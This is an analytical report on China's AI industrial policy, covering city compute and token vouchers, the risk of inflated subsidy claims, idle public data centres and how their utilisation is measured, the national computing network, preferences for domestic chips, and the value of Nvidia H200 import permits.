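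### A city's vouchers against Tencent's spending

Tencent's capital spending was 79.2 billion yuan in 2025, or about 217 million yuan a day, according to Yang Jie's 2026 interview with Tang Daosheng, the head of its cloud business. At that rate, Shanghai's voucher budget would last less than five days, using the higher figure of 1 billion yuan. Guiyang's would last about 16 hours and Wuhan's about 11 hours. All the AI support that Shenzhen and its districts planned for 2025, which Huanqiu (2025) puts at 4.5 billion yuan, would last about three weeks.

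Tencent's spending buys equipment that it will use for years and partly rent to other companies, while a voucher pays for a few months of rented computing. Firms also pay part of the bill themselves, so 1 billion yuan of vouchers at a 50 percent rate would support 2 billion yuan of computing. That is still only 2.5 percent of Tencent's annual spending, and many firms would have to share it.

Vouchers can therefore make a real difference to a company that adapts an open-weight model or trains a small one for a particular industry, though they can't bring its resources close to a platform's. The Foreign Policy Research Institute similarly concludes that vouchers suit smaller specialised models and start-ups' running costs but are much too small for training large general-purpose models.

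Even Tencent's capital spending fell short of its plan in 2025, growing by only 3 percent, and the company's president blamed the supply of chips. A bigger voucher budget alone is therefore unlikely to get start-ups many more chips.

### Thresholds that exclude small teams

Huxiu reports that applicants for Jiang'an's compute vouchers need either 5 million yuan of revenue in the previous year or at least 20 staff. Most teams of fewer than ten people fail both tests. The district spends 5 million yuan a year on a community for one-person companies, but most of those companies could not get its compute vouchers. Wuhan's city-wide scheme is more open and lets individual entrepreneurs in such communities apply.

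Cities may set thresholds partly because a small claim takes about as much work to check as a large one. But a city can keep the minimum low if it also keeps the payments small. Quanzhou, in the south-eastern province of Fujian, pays 30 percent of a firm's AI cloud bill, up to 100,000 yuan, once the bill passes 50,000 yuan a year. This would do little for a lab training its own model but could be quite useful to a small company building an application.

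Paperwork can exclude firms too. Shenzhen now rejects applications submitted through intermediaries, which shuts out the brokers that Branstetter and colleagues described but leaves small teams to assemble the documents themselves. Shanghai lets computing providers apply on their customers' behalf through the city's platform. This is easier for customers, but it gives providers a central role in claiming subsidies for their own sales.

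### Local providers and the wrong kind of voucher

Cities often want the money to support local data centres as well as local AI firms. A Jiang'an voucher works only on the district's own platform. Founders told Huxiu that this platform handled PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used tools for training and running models, less well than their usual cloud services did. If a firm's engineers have to spend months adapting its software to the platform, that work could cancel out a saving of 300,000 yuan.

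The tie also affects competition among providers. If a city approved only one data centre, its vouchers would give that centre customers with little reason to look elsewhere, even if the AI firms themselves competed fiercely. Shenzhen lowers this risk by letting any number of qualified providers register, though the 300-petaflop minimum excludes small ones. A favoured provider doesn't necessarily earn monopoly profits. Huxiu quotes the head of a local state-owned company whose computing centre had to offer cheap computing to attract firms to the area. The government subsidised the users, and the centre could not cover its depreciation.

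Other vouchers pay for things that many firms don't buy. Huxiu's sources say that most AI companies spend mainly on tokens, yet cities have often given them compute vouchers. Shenzhen's training voucher covers only training and the test runs that check a newly trained model, so a company can't use it for the everyday cost of answering customers' questions.

Token vouchers fit those firms better, but tokens are an awkward unit for a subsidy because one model can split the same Chinese text into several times as many tokens as another. A city that paid a fixed amount per token would pay more when a firm used the model that produced more tokens. Shanghai's sample audit for model vouchers records both the number of tokens and the amount the firm paid. Paying a percentage of that amount is safer, because the firm still saves money by choosing a cheaper model.

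### Inflated claims

Local audit reports have warned that firms can register in a city where they don't really operate and inflate their token use to collect subsidies, according to Huxiu. The easiest way to inflate a claim is probably for the firm to collude with its computing provider. Suppose a firm needs 1 million yuan of computing and has a voucher that covers 50 percent. If the claim is honest, the firm and the city each pay 500,000. If the provider bills 2 million instead, the firm and the city each pay 1 million, and the provider can secretly return 750,000 to the firm. The firm ends up paying 250,000, the provider keeps 1.25 million for computing worth 1 million, and the city pays twice what it should have.

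Idle machines make this cheaper, since a provider with spare capacity can run pointless jobs at little extra cost. (Tom's Hardware reports that some Chinese data centres have been running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity.)

Officials have responded with more checks. Applicants in Shanghai must report the start and end of each computing job to the second and bring the original logs to the review for spot checks. Shanghai's sample firm rented 11,520 chip-days (one chip for one day) and used 10,190 of them, or 88 percent. E-Town added an outside audit to its round for the first half of 2026. Under rules in force since August 2026, Jiangxi's provincial development and reform commission can recover money from firms that make false claims and hold providers liable for false evidence.

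These checks should catch invented jobs, but it is hard to tell from a log whether a real job was worth running. Rules against ownership ties also don't stop secret refunds between unrelated companies. The firm's own share of the bill is therefore an important safeguard, and a voucher that covers 80 percent weakens that safeguard.

### Do leading firms collect most of the money?

Huxiu claims that leading model companies get most of the benefit from computing subsidies, but it gives no figures for what each firm received. The published rules are better evidence, and in some places they favour larger projects.

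Beijing's *Compute Voucher Application Instructions* cover computing delivered up to March 2026. For approved projects with computing contracts of at least 20 million yuan, the city's economy and information technology bureau pays up to 20 percent of the bill, to a maximum of 5 million yuan. A company that qualifies only because it has a newly registered model gets up to 10 percent, to a maximum of 300,000 yuan. The new developer in the earlier example, with a bill of 2.76 million yuan, could get 276,480 yuan. An approved project with a 25-million-yuan contract could get 5 million yuan, eighteen times the subsidy for a bill nine times as large. Designated research institutes get the best terms, 50 percent and up to 30 million yuan.

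Beijing also makes it hard for a large platform to collect vouchers for using its own machines. The provider and the user can't own any shares in each other, even indirectly, or have directors in common. A lab with Alibaba as a shareholder could not claim for chips rented from Alibaba's cloud. This blocks some self-dealing, but an independent lab with a platform among its investors may have to rent elsewhere to use a voucher.

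Platforms can still gain by selling computing. For open-source projects, the Beijing bureau lets cloud businesses, including those of Baidu, Alibaba and ByteDance, submit claims for developers who publish their work on those clouds. The bureau pays the developers directly, but the arrangement gives developers a reason to use those clouds.

Caps on what each firm can receive limit how concentrated the vouchers can be. E-Town has 100 million yuan a year for compute vouchers and pays at most 20 million to one firm, so five firms could take the whole budget. The dispersion of the vouchers would then be 0.8 on the measure that Aghion and colleagues used, which is the lowest possible if the budget is fully spent and well above their average for manufacturing subsidies. Backing five companies is much better than backing one, but a sixth would get no vouchers, and the measure leaves out whatever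 else the five already had.

### Entry and survival

Neither Huxiu nor the Foreign Policy Research Institute measures whether vouchers have led more AI firms to enter the market or helped firms survive. The conflicting results for Innofund grants are a reason not to assume that vouchers have done either.

Researchers could use Shenzhen's rules to test this. A firm that registered 11 months before the bureau published its guide can get 60 percent of its bill covered, while one that registered 13 months before can get only 50 percent. Firms on either side of the one-year cutoff should otherwise be similar, so a researcher could compare how many in each group were still training models two years later. Comparing firms just above and below the 500,000-yuan minimum would be less reliable, since a firm can rent a little more computing power to reach it. Shenzhen and E-Town both announce the successful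 applicants before paying them, which would provide some of the data.

Jiangxi's rules require yearly performance evaluations, and its finance department is supposed to use the results when it revises the policy. Counting only vouchers issued or chips rented would miss firms that needed help but never qualified. The evaluations should also follow firms after the payments stop. Huxiu warns that start-ups could fail in large numbers if cities suddenly withdraw the subsidies, and recommends reducing them gradually over three to five years, about the duration that worked best in Barwick and colleagues' shipbuilding simulations.

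## Public data centres and the national computing network

Local governments issue vouchers and have also helped pay for data centres, as have state-owned companies. By June 2026 China had more than 500 AI computing centres in use and nearly 400 more planned or under construction, according to Huxiu's *500 AI Computing Centres Nationwide* (2026). Many of the centres lack customers, while the chips that AI labs most want are sold out.

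### Eastern Data, Western Computing

In 2022 the central government launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" project. Most of China's internet users and companies are in the east, while land and renewable power are cheaper in the west. Western centres take work that can wait, such as backups and offline analysis, while eastern ones handle requests that need an immediate reply (Yuan 2025, *How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres*). Western centres can also train AI models, since no user is waiting for each step.

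The network now has eight national hubs, ten clusters of data centres and three zones that coordinate computing with electricity supply, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Inner Mongolia shows why the idea appealed to planners. Green electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the climate allows natural cooling for nearly ten months a year, and data takes no more than 5 milliseconds to reach Beijing.

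### Who pays for a local data centre

Cities usually start by reducing the cost of a data centre's site. *Abundant electricity isn't enough*, published in the Strategist by the Australian think tank ASPI, lists subsidies, rent reductions, tax benefits and housing support among the incentives local governments offered. Shaanxi province was not one of the national computing network's chosen clusters, but it still built 22 large data centres and three industrial parks with the help of subsidies.

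The builder of a data centre may be a local state-owned company, a telecom operator or a private developer. In a July 2025 report carried by Malay Mail, Reuters found from government procurement documents that state investment in computing centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. These figures probably undercount public support, because tax breaks and cheap rent don't appear in procurement documents.

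Banks also lend to these projects. Securities Times reported that Bank of China promised in September 2026 to provide at least 300 billion yuan of finance for the computing industry by 2030, covering 100 major AI centres. The bank's partners include the three state telecom operators, an insurer and a leasing company.

Some cities also subsidise the customers. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, sets aside 128 million yuan a year for its computing and AI industries, including 50 million for compute vouchers and 20 million for model vouchers, according to Lian (2026). It has also set up an industry fund of 3 billion yuan.

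Because so many parties share the cost, a centre can go ahead without anyone being sure that it will have customers. A project manager at a server company told Reuters that investors and local governments expected the state to be the buyer and tended to build without considering real demand. According to Huxiu, local officials are judged on investment, racks and petaflops, while operators earn money by selling chip time by the hour. A centre full of unpopular chips can therefore meet the officials' targets and still lose the operator a lot of money.

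### The reported 2 trillion yuan

In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan on data centres over five years, not counting the platforms' own spending. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said most of the money would come from sovereign debt, including very long-term special bonds, and from state investment funds. Bank loans and private capital would make up the rest. State telecom operators would run most of the centres.

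The closest official source for Bloomberg's figure is older and covers more than data centres. In January 2025, Shen Zhulin, deputy head of the National Data Administration, said data infrastructure would attract about 400 billion yuan of direct investment a year, or 2 trillion over five years (Fan, 2025, *National data infra design underway*). Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) treats the two figures as the same. They may well be, but Shen was forecasting investment in general, whereas Bloomberg described a plan that the state would mostly fund.

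On 31 July 2026, NDRC spokesperson Jiang Yi gave a larger figure, forecasting 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Jiang added that computing relies mainly on investment by companies, and Securities Times notes that the estimate came from research institutions. Officials have therefore published a forecast of mostly corporate investment, not a state budget of 2 trillion yuan.

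Even the larger figure comes to only about $118 billion a year, while Trivium China puts the combined capital spending of the big American cloud companies at $760 billion in 2026.

### How the boom overshot

Chinese authorities issued 458 tenders related to AI computing centres in 2024, by Huxiu's count. The boom spread well beyond the big cities. Dong'e county in Shandong, for example, planned a 1.5 billion yuan centre.

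By July 2025, Reuters had found more than 100 cancelled data-centre projects over 18 months, compared with 11 in all of 2023. Four of its sources estimated that existing centres were running at around 20 to 30 percent of capacity.

Cancelling a data centre project loses a city relatively little money if it hasn't yet bought the chips. Finished centres cost more to keep and are harder to give up. ASPI Strategist reports that Guizhou, an early showcase for the western strategy, has not turned a profit on its data centres despite large subsidies. China's shipbuilding boom similarly left idle yards.

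### The NDRC's controls on new projects

The NDRC began a nationwide assessment of data centres in early 2025. According to Reuters, which relied on a document and unnamed sources, the new controls had four main parts:

- closer scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025
- a purchase agreement, so that a customer commits to buying computing power before the project goes ahead
- a minimum rate of use
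- a ban on local governments taking part in small computing projects.

ASPI Strategist reports that Beijing has told all data centres to reach at least 60 percent use, and has ruled out new large ones in cities where use of existing centres is below 50 percent. Reuters' source did not give the thresholds.

The purchase agreement deals most directly with the habit of building first and looking for tenants later. It could also favour large companies, because a platform can credibly promise to buy computing power for several years and a start-up with a year's cash can't. Builders who need a signed contract will therefore tend to design their centres for the platforms. A city could also get around the requirement by asking one of its own state-owned companies to sign.

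Enforcement seems uneven. Securities Times reported in September 2026 that officials were approving projects that already had orders and bringing in professional operators. But in November the state newspaper Economic Daily was still urging that new centres have agreed uses and buyers before approval, which suggests that some were being approved without them.

Construction continues where demand is strong. The city of Beijing planned to add 50,000 petaflops in the second half of 2026, which would take its total above 130,000 (Deng 2026, *China, long seen as the world's factory*).

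### What utilisation measures

Utilisation is the share of available computing time that customers actually use:

Utilisation = chip-hours used / chip-hours available

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the MIIT, estimates that AI centres had 3.8 billion chip-hours available in 2025 and that customers used 1.4 billion, or 36.8 percent. The estimate probably leaves out many chips. About 434,000 chips running all year would supply 3.8 billion hours, while Huxiu estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC alone can make around 2.6 million AI chips a year. If the missing chips are mainly in the platforms' own busy clusters, national use is higher than 36.8 percent.

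Zhang Jin of Tencent Cloud uses a different measure, which gives 30 percent. According to a July 2026 Huxiu article on the "computing bubble", he multiplies the average load on chips (0.5) by the average share of their rated performance that they deliver (about 0.6). A centre whose chips were always fully loaded but performed only at the average level would therefore score 60 percent.

The news site Guancha lists five meanings of utilisation in the industry:

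1. whether the racks contain equipment
2. whether the equipment is switched on
3. how heavily the chips are loaded
4. how much training gets done after delays and faults
5. whether the computing power brings in paying customers.

Guancha uses the list to criticise a JPMorgan report for saying that up to 80 percent of Chinese data centres may be idle, because the figure combines ordinary and AI data centres. Guo (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, also compares two different measures in *Making 500 AI Computing Centres Useful and Profitable*, setting China's 36.8 percent against a vacancy rate of 1 percent in North American data centres. A vacancy rate measures unlet space, and a tenant can rent a full rack and leave its chips idle.

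### What an idle chip costs

Huxiu describes a centre with roughly 1,000 chips that costs more than 30 million yuan a year to run. Less than half of its rack space is filled, and the servers it has installed are less than 30 percent used. If the cost is exactly 30 million yuan and full capacity is 1,000 chips, then

Cost per useful chip-hour = 30,000,000 / (1,000 × 8,760 × utilisation)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year.

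| Utilisation | Useful chip-hours a year | Cost of each (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.88 million | 3.81 |
| 60% | 5.26 million | 5.71 |
| 30% | 2.63 million | 11.42 |
| 15% | 1.31 million | 22.83 |

If half the racks were filled and those servers were 30 percent used, the centre would run at 15 percent of its capacity. Each useful hour would cost six times as much as it would at 90 percent. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because idle chips use less electricity and the owner may not have bought chips for the empty racks.

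Cheap power in western China can't make up for low use of data centres. ASPI Strategist gives prices as low as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour for some western solar projects and up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. If a chip and its cooling draw one kilowatt (an assumed figure), the western site saves 0.24 yuan an hour. A fall in utilisation from 60 to 30 percent adds 5.71 yuan to the hourly cost.

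Huxiu puts the break-even point for small western operators at about 70 percent utilisation. In the example, that implies a price of 4.89 yuan per hour, and at 30 percent utilisation the centre would recover only 43 percent of its costs. It would still gain by selling an idle hour at any price above the cost of the extra electricity, so idle centres have a strong incentive to undercut each other. Guo finds that most centres with fewer than 500 chips are losing money in a price war. This is a clear case of involution, far from monopoly pricing, and it benefits customers who can use the chips on offer.

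### Why shortage and surplus coexisted in 2026

Alibaba's chief executive told investors that hardly any chips in the company's cloud were idle, according to Huxiu. Economic Daily reports that a leading AI lab stopped accepting new subscribers because it was close to the limit of its computing power. But other data centres stood half empty, because computing power in one place is often a poor substitute for computing power elsewhere.

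The type of chip matters most for AI labs. Guo finds that centres with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are running almost full, while most centres with lesser-known brands are idle. Chips improve quickly, and Huxiu warns that many centres become outdated before they have earned back their cost. But Guo reports that some high-end chips still sell for 70 percent of their original price after five years, so a scarce older chip can be worth more than an unpopular new one.

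Much of this is due to software. Many AI programs are written for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and engineers have to adapt and retest them before they run well on another brand of chip. Smaller chipmakers offer fewer tools and less help. Performance also depends on the links between chips, and Guancha notes that 1,000 badly connected chips can get less done than 200 well-tuned ones.

Some of the waste is fixable. Economic Daily describes projects where utilisation stayed low because the local team didn't know the chips' software libraries. It rose above 80 percent after the manufacturer's engineers came to work on site.

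Much of the capacity is also in the wrong place. Guo gives these regional shares, with the figures for demand being market estimates:

| Region | Share of AI computing capacity | Share of demand |
|---|---|---|
| East | 55.9% | 74% |
| Central | 10.6% | 12% |
| West | 32.6% | 11% |
| North-east | 0.9% | 3% |

Sending more computing work west would even this out, but data from some regions takes 100 milliseconds to reach Shanghai. That delay is too long for a self-driving car, though it is probably fine for a chatbot that takes several seconds to answer, and it hardly matters for a training run that stays within one site. Distance is therefore a weaker reason for a centre to sit idle than having the wrong chips.

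Demand also varies over time. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026), Zheng Zheng, an executive at a Shanghai network company, says that capacity is tight at peak hours and idle at other times, with no lower off-peak price to spread the load. Over a longer period, the kind of work customers need has changed. According to Guo, centres typically take two to three years to build, and many planned for training or data storage opened when customers mainly wanted inference (running models that are already trained).

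### Linking the sites and selling spare capacity

In 2025 the MIIT and the three state telecom operators were working on a national cloud service that would sell spare computing power from many data centres. Chen Yili, an engineer at the MIIT's think tank, described a system in which customers would state how much computing power they needed without having to know which chips supplied it. Reuters reports that Chen's slides gave 2028 as the target for standardised connections between public centres.

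Part of the national computing network now exists. According to Xinhua, a national platform is connecting local platforms across 31 provincial-level regions and has more than 10,000 business users and over 200 service providers. More than 70 transmission corridors link the main hubs with other key regions.

A shared marketplace can help a customer find an idle chip, but moving a job between centres automatically is much harder. In China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026), Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory, says about 70 percent of the country's computing resources are already in a shared database that updates in real time. He expects the network to start coordinating jobs within companies or between cooperating firms over the next five years, but says moving work freely between providers could take one or two decades.

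One obstacle is that a job runs much less efficiently when it is spread across different brands of chip. Another, Economic Daily notes, is that centres with different owners have no trusted way to measure the work they do for each other and settle the bills.

The best result so far comes from Zhengzhou, where a core site of the national supercomputing network runs tens of thousands of Chinese chips. An executive at the operator, a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon, told Guiyang Daily that moving work between centres and smoothing out peaks in demand had raised utilisation across the network from under 50 percent to full load. If the company's account is accurate and other networks can do the same, China could gain a lot of computing power without buying more chips, though it would still be short of the most advanced ones.

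### Can independent labs do without the platforms?

Labs such as Moonshot and Zhipu compete with Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which also rent out computing power. During a chip shortage in 2024, internet companies cancelled start-ups' contracts. A supplier with no large AI business of its own would have less reason to do so.

The state telecom operators come closest to being such a supplier. Guo puts their share of the computing-centre market at 28 percent, ahead of public cloud companies at 25 percent and specialist computing firms at 22 percent. If Guo's four groups cover the whole market, local state-owned platforms have the remaining quarter. The telecom operators are profitable overall, and China Mobile's revenue from AI computing services rose 130 percent in the first half of 2026, so they evidently have paying customers, unlike many local state-owned centres.

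There is little evidence, however, that public centres serve leading labs. Xinhua doesn't break down the national platform's 10,000 business users, so they could nearly all be small firms running other companies' models. Huxiu lists DeepSeek, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the companies drawn to western computing cities such as Ulanqab, Qingyang and Zhongwei. That shows DeepSeek using the same regions as the big tech companies, but not whether it rents from a public centre or runs its own machines.

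The biggest companies mostly rely on their own investment. According to Economic Daily, the leading internet companies' clusters are fully occupied with training their own models and serving customers. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies have set up operations in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The platforms also invest abroad. ByteDance alone has put more than $2.1 billion into computing in the Malaysian state of Johor, according to Huxiu. It would be unlikely to do this if China's half-empty public centres met its needs.

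An independent lab can't easily copy them, and it may have to wait behind other customers to rent good chips. Huxiu reports that leading computing suppliers already have orders stretching to 2028.

Public and platform capacity can also overlap. In Shaoguan, Guangdong province, China Telecom owns and operates a centre with 10,000 of Alibaba's Zhenwu chips, and Alibaba Cloud provides cloud and AI services, according to *Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026* (Raymond, 2026). Customers rent through China Telecom and pay for what they use, but they depend partly on Alibaba's technology. Such partnerships may become more common, because Economic Daily recommends that struggling local state-owned centres hand management to specialists or leading vendors.

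Public centres are probably most useful to companies that build applications or adapt small open-weight models. These companies often need only a few ordinary chips, and they benefit from the price war among idle centres. A lab training a leading model needs thousands of well-connected chips at once, which few local centres can supply. The telecom operators' large clusters could supply them if the operators reserved time for independent labs on the same terms as for the platforms.

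That would leave the labs heavily dependent on three state-owned companies. If the draft Bloomberg described goes ahead, those companies will run most of the new national network and buy at least 80 percent of its technology, including chips, from Chinese suppliers.

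## Preference for Chinese chips and barriers to foreign AI firms

Chinese governments help companies pay for domestic AI chips, keep foreign chips out of many publicly funded data centres and limit how many Nvidia chips enter the country. The United States has also restricted exports of AI chips to China since 2022, which partly explains Nvidia's decline there. Huawei has gained the most, but it still has several Chinese competitors.

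### Subsidies and cheap electricity

In 2024 the city of Beijing drafted a subsidy for firms that buy Chinese-made graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work. The draft tied the subsidy to a firm's investment in computing but gave no amounts, according to the South China Morning Post's *Beijing to push subsidies for local firms to buy China-made chips*. The city wanted to be self-sufficient in AI computing by 2027. Some local offers are tiny, such as in Yuzhong, a district of Chongqing, which pays up to 200,000 yuan under its 2025 computing policy to domestic-technology projects that have won a national honour or joined a national pilot.

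Electricity discounts are probably worth more, and data centres that use foreign chips don't qualify for them. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers' electric bills* (2025) cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that local governments were cutting power bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres. The Standard's *China subsidizes power for tech firms to boost domestic AI chip development* lists Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia as the provinces and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent among the beneficiaries.

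These accounts all come from one newspaper report, and power in these provinces can be cheap for other reasons. Data centres in Qingyang, a computing hub in Gansu, pay 0.398 yuan per kilowatt-hour because they get wind and solar power directly, according to China Electronics News (2026).

The discounts followed complaints to regulators from technology companies about the cost of using Chinese chips. Zhuang, writing for the Taiwanese financial site cnyes, reports that these chips are 30 to 50 percent less energy-efficient than Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export limits. If that means 30 to 50 percent less work per unit of electricity, a job that takes 1,000 kilowatt-hours on H20s would cost the following at 0.40 yuan per kilowatt-hour:

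| Chip | Electricity needed (kWh) | Full price (yuan) | With 50% discount (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 1,000 | 400 | Not eligible |
| Chinese chip, 30% less efficient | 1,429 | 571 | 286 |
| Chinese chip, 50% less efficient | 2,000 | 800 | 400 |

The full discount therefore cancels the extra power cost even in the worst case. It doesn't cover the cost of slower training or of having engineers rewrite software, and power is a fairly small part of the total cost. A chip that draws one kilowatt, including cooling, uses 0.40 yuan of electricity an hour, while a useful chip-hour in the 1,000-chip centre described earlier cost 3.81 yuan even at 90 percent utilisation.

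### Foreign chips in state-funded data centres

In August 2025, officials reportedly told data-centre operators to buy at least half of their chips from Chinese makers (PC Gamer, *Raising a digital digit to Nvidia*). Three months later, two unnamed sources told Reuters about a stricter rule requiring new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips (The Jakarta Post, *China bans foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, sources say*, 2025). Under this rule, projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel orders for them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case.

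The sources didn't know whether the rule applied nationwide or name the agency behind it. It could affect many data centres, because most in China have received some state money. Reuters counted more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021. The rule also applied to private companies, since one of the suspended projects belonged to one.

The draft national plan that Bloomberg described would allow up to 20 percent foreign technology, so either the ban on foreign chips has exceptions or planners expect to use that share for equipment other than chips.

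### Nvidia imports at the end of 2026

Nvidia has newer chips than the H200, but the H200 is still better than Chinese alternatives for training AI models. The US and Chinese governments have each blocked it at different times. The dates of US actions below come mainly from ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

| Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
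| 2022 to November 2025 | Requires licences for advanced chips and bars the H200 | Discourages purchases of Nvidia chips during 2025 |
| December 2025 to July 2026 | Allows H200 sales to approved buyers, with case-by-case licences from January | Tells some firms they can buy limited numbers for training |
| August to November 2026 | Keeps the licensing system in place | Licenses small deliveries and withholds approval for large ones |

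By May 2026 the US had approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies. In mid-July, however, an American official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). China approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's American licence covered up to 100,000 chips, but that most of those had to stay outside the mainland.

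AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports, citing Reuters' sources, that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese approval in early November. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that on 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, but didn't give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent.

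The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, and hardly any had arrived before mid-July. If all 600,000 came from those sales, they would have cost an average of only $4,000 each. Chinese platforms have ordered more than 3 million of a much weaker Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a list price of nearly $12,000. Even at that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 200,000 chips. The estimate may be too high, or many of the chips may have reached Hong Kong outside Nvidia's licensed sales.

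Whatever the exact number, Chinese restrictions now limit H200 sales separately from American ones. Before December 2025, nobody could tell how many H200s China would have let in, because the US barred them. Now Washington has approved chips that Chinese buyers want, but the Chinese government is keeping most of those chips out. Lifting the remaining American limits might therefore do little for Nvidia's sales unless Chinese policy also changed.

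### What an import permit is worth

By late October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier. A company with permission to import avoids much of that price. Suppose it pays 2 million yuan per server, roughly the unofficial price a year before (the real licensed price may differ). Several big internet companies each obtained about 10,000 H200s, enough for 1,250 servers, so each would have saved

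1,250 × (6 million − 2 million) = 5 billion yuan

This is at least five times Shanghai's yearly voucher budget, and the permit doesn't appear in any subsidy total. The permit resembles the oil import quotas in Stigler's example, which were valuable because officials limited who could have them.

DeepSeek may benefit as well as the platforms. In July, officials told DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance that they could get some H200s, according to a report by The Information that AsiaOne cites. Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. But a young lab without a permit has to pay the street price, rent chips from a permit holder, or use Chinese chips. A policy meant to protect chipmakers can therefore also protect larger AI labs from smaller ones.

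### Is Huawei a protected monopoly?

The research firm IDC counts AI accelerators, the chips that train and run models in data centres. TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives its figures for the first half of the year:

| Supplier | Share of chips shipped in China |
|---|---|
| Nvidia | 34% |
| Huawei | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 7% |
| Cambricon | 5% |
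| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 4% |
| Hygon | 3% |
| All others | 19% |

Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000 the year before, while Nvidia's shipments fell 44 percent to 678,000. Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU start-up, has no separate figure and is presumably counted among the others.

Huawei's share of domestic makers' shipments is between 42 percent (28/66), if all the unnamed suppliers are Chinese, and 60 percent (28/47), if none are. The lower figure is probably closer to the true share, because IDC tracks 11 Chinese suppliers and the table lists only five.

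Estimates of Nvidia's share vary widely. In 2025 Nvidia said it had none of the Chinese AI chip market, but its executives were lobbying against export controls and so had a reason to stress their losses. In autumn 2026 Huawei's Eric Xu said the company's Ascend chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews (2026). That contradicts IDC's count for the first half, though Huawei may have moved ahead since. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) points out that IDC didn't say which Nvidia products it counted or whether they included advanced chips such as the B200, which the US bars from China.

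The consultancy TrendForce uses a different measure, the market for AI servers. It expects foreign chips to fall from 34 percent of that market in 2025 to 21 percent in 2026, according to *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026). Domestic chip suppliers would have 56 percent in 2026, and chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves the other 23 percent.

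Huawei leads a protected market but is not a monopolist. The published preferences are for Chinese chips in general, and nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers increased their shipments. Alibaba can also threaten to use more of its own chips if Huawei raises prices. An independent lab cannot make that threat, and if it bought from Alibaba's T-Head instead, it would depend on a rival model developer.

Competition could also weaken earlier in the supply chain, at the chip manufacturing stage. US sanctions on chipmaking equipment have left leading Chinese manufacturers such as SMIC short of advanced capacity. A chip designer that can't get manufacturing capacity can't take customers from Huawei, however good its design. This capacity has the same role as Stigler's oil-bearing land, and how manufacturers and officials ration it may matter more for competition than the number of chip designers.

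Nvidia's Jensen Huang argues that US restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks the US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). The history partly supports Huang. By the time Washington agreed to sales of Nvidia's H200 chips, the Chinese government had turned to promoting local chips, according to the Associated Press article *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026). But Amodei could accept that the controls helped Huawei and still think it more important to limit China's computing power.

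### The infant-industry case and its cost to labs

A new chip has few users, so programmers write little software for it, which gives other customers a reason to avoid it. Reuters found that developers who were used to Nvidia's software were reluctant to switch, even where Chinese chips rivalled some Nvidia products. If officials make large companies buy the chips anyway, chipmakers get revenue and learn about faults that only appear in real use. Their engineers can also help customers on site, which is how some underused data centres got more out of their chips.

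Economists usually set two conditions for protecting an infant industry, drawn from the work of John Stuart Mill and Charles Bastable. The industry must eventually survive without protection, and the later benefits must outweigh the cost of protecting it.

An example with invented numbers shows how using Chinese chips might raise a lab's costs. If a foreign chip rents for 10 yuan an hour and a training run takes a million hours, the run costs 10 million yuan. If a Chinese chip rents for 7 yuan an hour but does half as much work in that time, the same run takes two million hours and costs 14 million yuan.

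- The first run on Chinese chips costs 2 million hours × 7 yuan = 14 million yuan, plus 2 million to adapt the software.
- Later runs cost 14 million yuan if the software needs no more work.
- If the Chinese chip improves until it does 70 percent as much work as the foreign one, the work of one foreign-chip hour costs 7/0.7 = 10 yuan. A run then costs 10 million yuan, and the lab no longer loses money by using Chinese chips.

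The software cost is a much heavier burden on small labs. Two million yuan adds 20 percent to a budget of 10 million but only 0.2 percent to a budget of 1 billion. A platform can also spread the cost over many models, and it may have its own chip engineers.

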